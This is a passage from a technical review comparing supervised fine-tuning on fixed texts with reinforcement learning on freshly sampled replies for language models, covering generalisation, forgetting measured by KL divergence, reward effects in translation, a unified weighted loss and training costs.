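Both the source and the number of replies made a large difference. The standard errors are about 0.4 and don't include variation between training runs, so the best mixture's lead over GRPO is too small to show that it is better. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture also roughly tied with GRPO, at 42.6 against 42.5.

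Hou and colleagues increased SFT's training data in two steps. They first matched the number of correct replies that GRPO had seen (39,623), which brought SFT's general score to slightly below GRPO's. They then added 98,641 replies with wrong answers, which closed the rest of the gap. SFT gave every reply a weight of 1, but a pass/fail reward would have given 71% of the final dataset a weight of 0. Hou and colleagues suggest that the replies with wrong answers helped because they contained correct intermediate steps.

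Repeating the data worked less well than adding new replies. Three passes over the correct replies took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full dataset but gave a lower general score. Larger datasets also contained more of the rarely used solution methods, such as colouring arguments. When Hou and colleagues removed replies that used rare methods, the trained model used those methods less often on other tasks. This test doesn't show how much those methods contributed to the overall score.

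The best SFT data came from the model trained with GRPO, so reinforcement learning had to be run first. The experiment shows that SFT on a fixed dataset can reproduce most of the gain from reinforcement learning, but it is weaker evidence that SFT could have achieved that gain alone. SFT on the 14B model's replies remained seven points behind GRPO, even with the same number of texts.

Answer format may explain part of the apparently weaker generalisation. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the GRPO model scored 45.7 and the SFT model trained on one reply per problem from the 14B model scored 1.1. Guessing would give about 10, so the SFT model was probably not answering in the expected form. Without MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+, GRPO's lead over that model falls from 8.8 points to 3.0. Its lead over the SFT model trained on one reply per problem from the GRPO-trained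 model falls from 5.0 to 1.6.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also traces much of SFT's apparent weakness to its data. Training with one fixed set of instructions made the model depend on their wording. On decision-making tasks, SFT matched or exceeded reinforcement learning when the training data used varied instructions and included written reasoning.

### What the model forgets

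A model can get worse at old tasks when it learns a new one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT weakened them. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

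To separate the source of the texts from the use of negative weights, they compared four methods on the science questions:

| Source of the texts | No negative weights | With negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own new replies | REINFORCE with weights of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed texts from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. At least on this task, the outcome therefore depended on whether the texts were freshly sampled or fixed, not on the negative weights. Training on the fixed texts with plain negative weights was too unstable to include, so the fourth method, SimPO, uses a different loss.

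Shenfeld and colleagues explain the result by how far training moves the model. Suppose B and C both count as correct in the toy example. Keeping only the correct replies and refitting gives probabilities of 0, 0.75 and 0.25, with a KL divergence from the starting model of log(1/0.4) = 0.92. SFT on a dataset containing only C produces an equally correct model, but its divergence is log(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first solution is the closest to the starting model of all fully correct ones.

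Their proof that policy gradients reach this closest solution assumes that training consists of exact rounds of selecting and refitting. In the toy example, small gradient steps don't quite reach it, because they raise B's score faster than C's. When A's probability has fallen to 1%, B's is about 95% and C's is about 4%. The divergence is then about 1.0, still much less than for the dataset of Cs.

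The divergence also predicted forgetting across methods. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition task and 71% in the language models. Both figures use KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the starting model. The proof concerns KL(π‖π₀), which explained 93% of the variation in the image task.

SFT on texts from a model that had finished reinforcement learning gave the same balance between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, so the benefit did not depend on continuous sampling. In the image task, SFT on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model caused even less forgetting.

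Fresh sampling may also recover some of the performance lost during prolonged supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a Llama model's success rate at a card game with altered rules peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% as SFT continued. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 15.4%. These results are preliminary and come from a single game, and the recovery was only partial when SFT had gone on too long.

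### Did the reward cause the improvement?

In an older dispute about the weights themselves, Choshen, Fox and colleagues doubted that REINFORCE improved machine translation because of its reward (*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, 2019). Using BLEU as the reward had raised their system's score only from 30.31 to 30.73. They suspected that training mainly concentrated probability on words the model already favoured.

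Even a constant reward can make the most likely words more likely. If A, B and C all get the same reward, the average update is zero, but the model writes A most often, so most individual updates raise A's probability. In a simulation with about 30,000 possible words, a single update with a constant reward usually increased the total probability of the ten most likely words. With an informative reward, the best word became the most probable after 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place.

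Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, could not reproduce the claim that a constant reward improves translation about as much as a real one. They adapted a translation model to a different kind of text:

| Training on the new texts | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 19.74 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 19.74 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU as reward | 22.34 |
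| REINFORCE, BLEU minus a running average | 24.31 |
| Ordinary likelihood training on reference translations | 28.25 |

The constant reward concentrated the probabilities more than the BLEU reward did but brought no improvement. When the model had already trained on the same kind of text, even the best method gained only about one point, which may explain Choshen and colleagues' small gains. The last row shows that training on fixed texts can win easily when good references exist. But reference translations contain much more information than a score, so this result isn't evidence for likelihood training where only scores are available.

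The results for TOPR and iw-SFT showed that weights matter on fixed texts too. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) applied this idea to pretraining, when a model first learns language from fixed documents. It compared ways of using reward scores on those documents, including reward-weighted regression with exponential weights, advantage-weighted regression with a baseline for each token, and unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of tokens in segments that score below a threshold.

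Conditional training labels text as good or bad and trains on all of it with equal weight. The model can learn grammar and facts from a badly scored document without associating its style with the label for good text. The experiments supported using preferences from the start of pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning.

### One weighted loss for every kind of text

Fixed texts can also teach a model strategies that it then learns to choose between by training on fresh samples. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used SFT to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model one or both of two strategies for arithmetic puzzles, working forwards from the input or backwards from the result. Accuracy after SFT was about 80% in all cases. Reinforcement learning on harder puzzles then raised the models that knew both strategies above 95%, because they learned which strategy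 suited which puzzle. Models that knew only one levelled off at 50–60%. Reinforcement learning never produced a new strategy, so the models could choose only from the strategies in the fixed texts.

Song and colleagues combine the two kinds of text throughout training. They store every text with one weight per token and train on all of them with

$$L = -\frac{1}{T_B}\sum_{(z,w)\in B}\;\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\log\pi_\theta(z_\ell \mid z_{<\ell}),$$

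where B is a batch of token sequences z with weights w, and $T_B$ is the number of tokens in the batch that don't belong to prompts. Only the weights depend on the source:

| Source | Weight on prompt tokens | Weight on the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | no prompt | 1 |
| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 |
| Correct model samples | 0 | 1 divided by the share of correct replies |
| Wrong model samples | 0 | 0 |

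The weighting of model samples is that of MaxRL without a baseline, so no weight is negative.

One program generates replies with a recent copy of the model and adds them to a shared store. Another trains on batches drawn from the store and periodically sends its updated parameters to the generator. The system doesn't use importance ratios to correct for the delay, so it fits the model to the correct replies of a slightly older version, much like reward-weighted regression with overlapping rounds.

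The 124-million-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained from scratch on a mix of 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, a smaller set of worked puzzles, and its own puzzle solutions. It solved more puzzles than a model trained in separate stages, first on the text, then on the worked puzzles, and then with reinforcement learning. The best mixed schedules also did better on puzzles larger than any in training. On the main puzzle sets, mixing was more accurate at the largest and smallest computing budgets, but separate stages were more accurate at intermediate ones. Mixing worked puzzles into pretraining preserved general abilities about as well as leaving them out.

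The second set of experiments used a 0.76-billion-parameter model and mixed up to 5% general text into reinforcement learning on mathematics. Mathematics accuracy fell very slightly, and the model predicted general text better than before. Programming accuracy fell as the share of general text rose, but after later reinforcement learning on programming, all the mixed models overtook the one trained in stages. A KL penalty towards the starting model also reduced forgetting, but no setting that Song and colleagues tried gave the same combination of benefits.

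Both sides of these comparisons used fresh samples and MaxRL, so they tested when to use fixed texts, not whether fixed texts can replace sampling. The models were small, most runs trained on one task at a time, and no mixture was best on every measure. Adapting a finished model to a new task still needs a separate stage.

### What each method costs

| | Fixed texts | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
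| Sampling | None for human texts, once for generated ones | Throughout training |
| Reuse | Many passes, with diminishing returns | A few steps per batch |
| Memory | The model and its optimiser | Also the generator and often other models |
| Tuning | Learning rate, number of passes, weights | Also sampling temperature, replies per prompt and delay |

Sampling usually adds the most time to training. In the set-up that Ackermann and colleagues timed, it took over 100 times as long as an ordinary update. But building a fixed dataset of generated texts can also take a lot of sampling. Hou and colleagues allowed up to 128 attempts to obtain one correct reply to a problem, whereas their GRPO run used eight replies per problem. However, later training runs can reuse the dataset.

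The test with three passes over the correct replies showed that reuse has limits. In Song and colleagues' puzzle experiments, reuse worked better when they spread out the repeats. Their two best mixed schedules made two and four passes over the worked puzzles during pretraining, whereas too much training on them in a separate stage lowered the final accuracy.

Memory use depends on the method. At two bytes per parameter, each additional copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, not counting the working memory for long replies. Fresh sampling may need a copy for generation, a reference model for the KL penalty, a reward model and, for PPO, a critic. A program that checks answers can replace the reward model, and group baselines can replace the critic. Fixed-text training can do without all four models, although some methods, such as ASFT, still keep a reference model.

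Fresh sampling also has more settings to tune, and combining it with fixed texts means tuning the balance between the two as well. Song and colleagues compared their single loss with two separate losses combined using a coefficient. The separate losses often did better on one set of puzzles, but the best coefficient varied between configurations. The single loss has no coefficient, though someone still has to choose the proportions of the data and when to change them.
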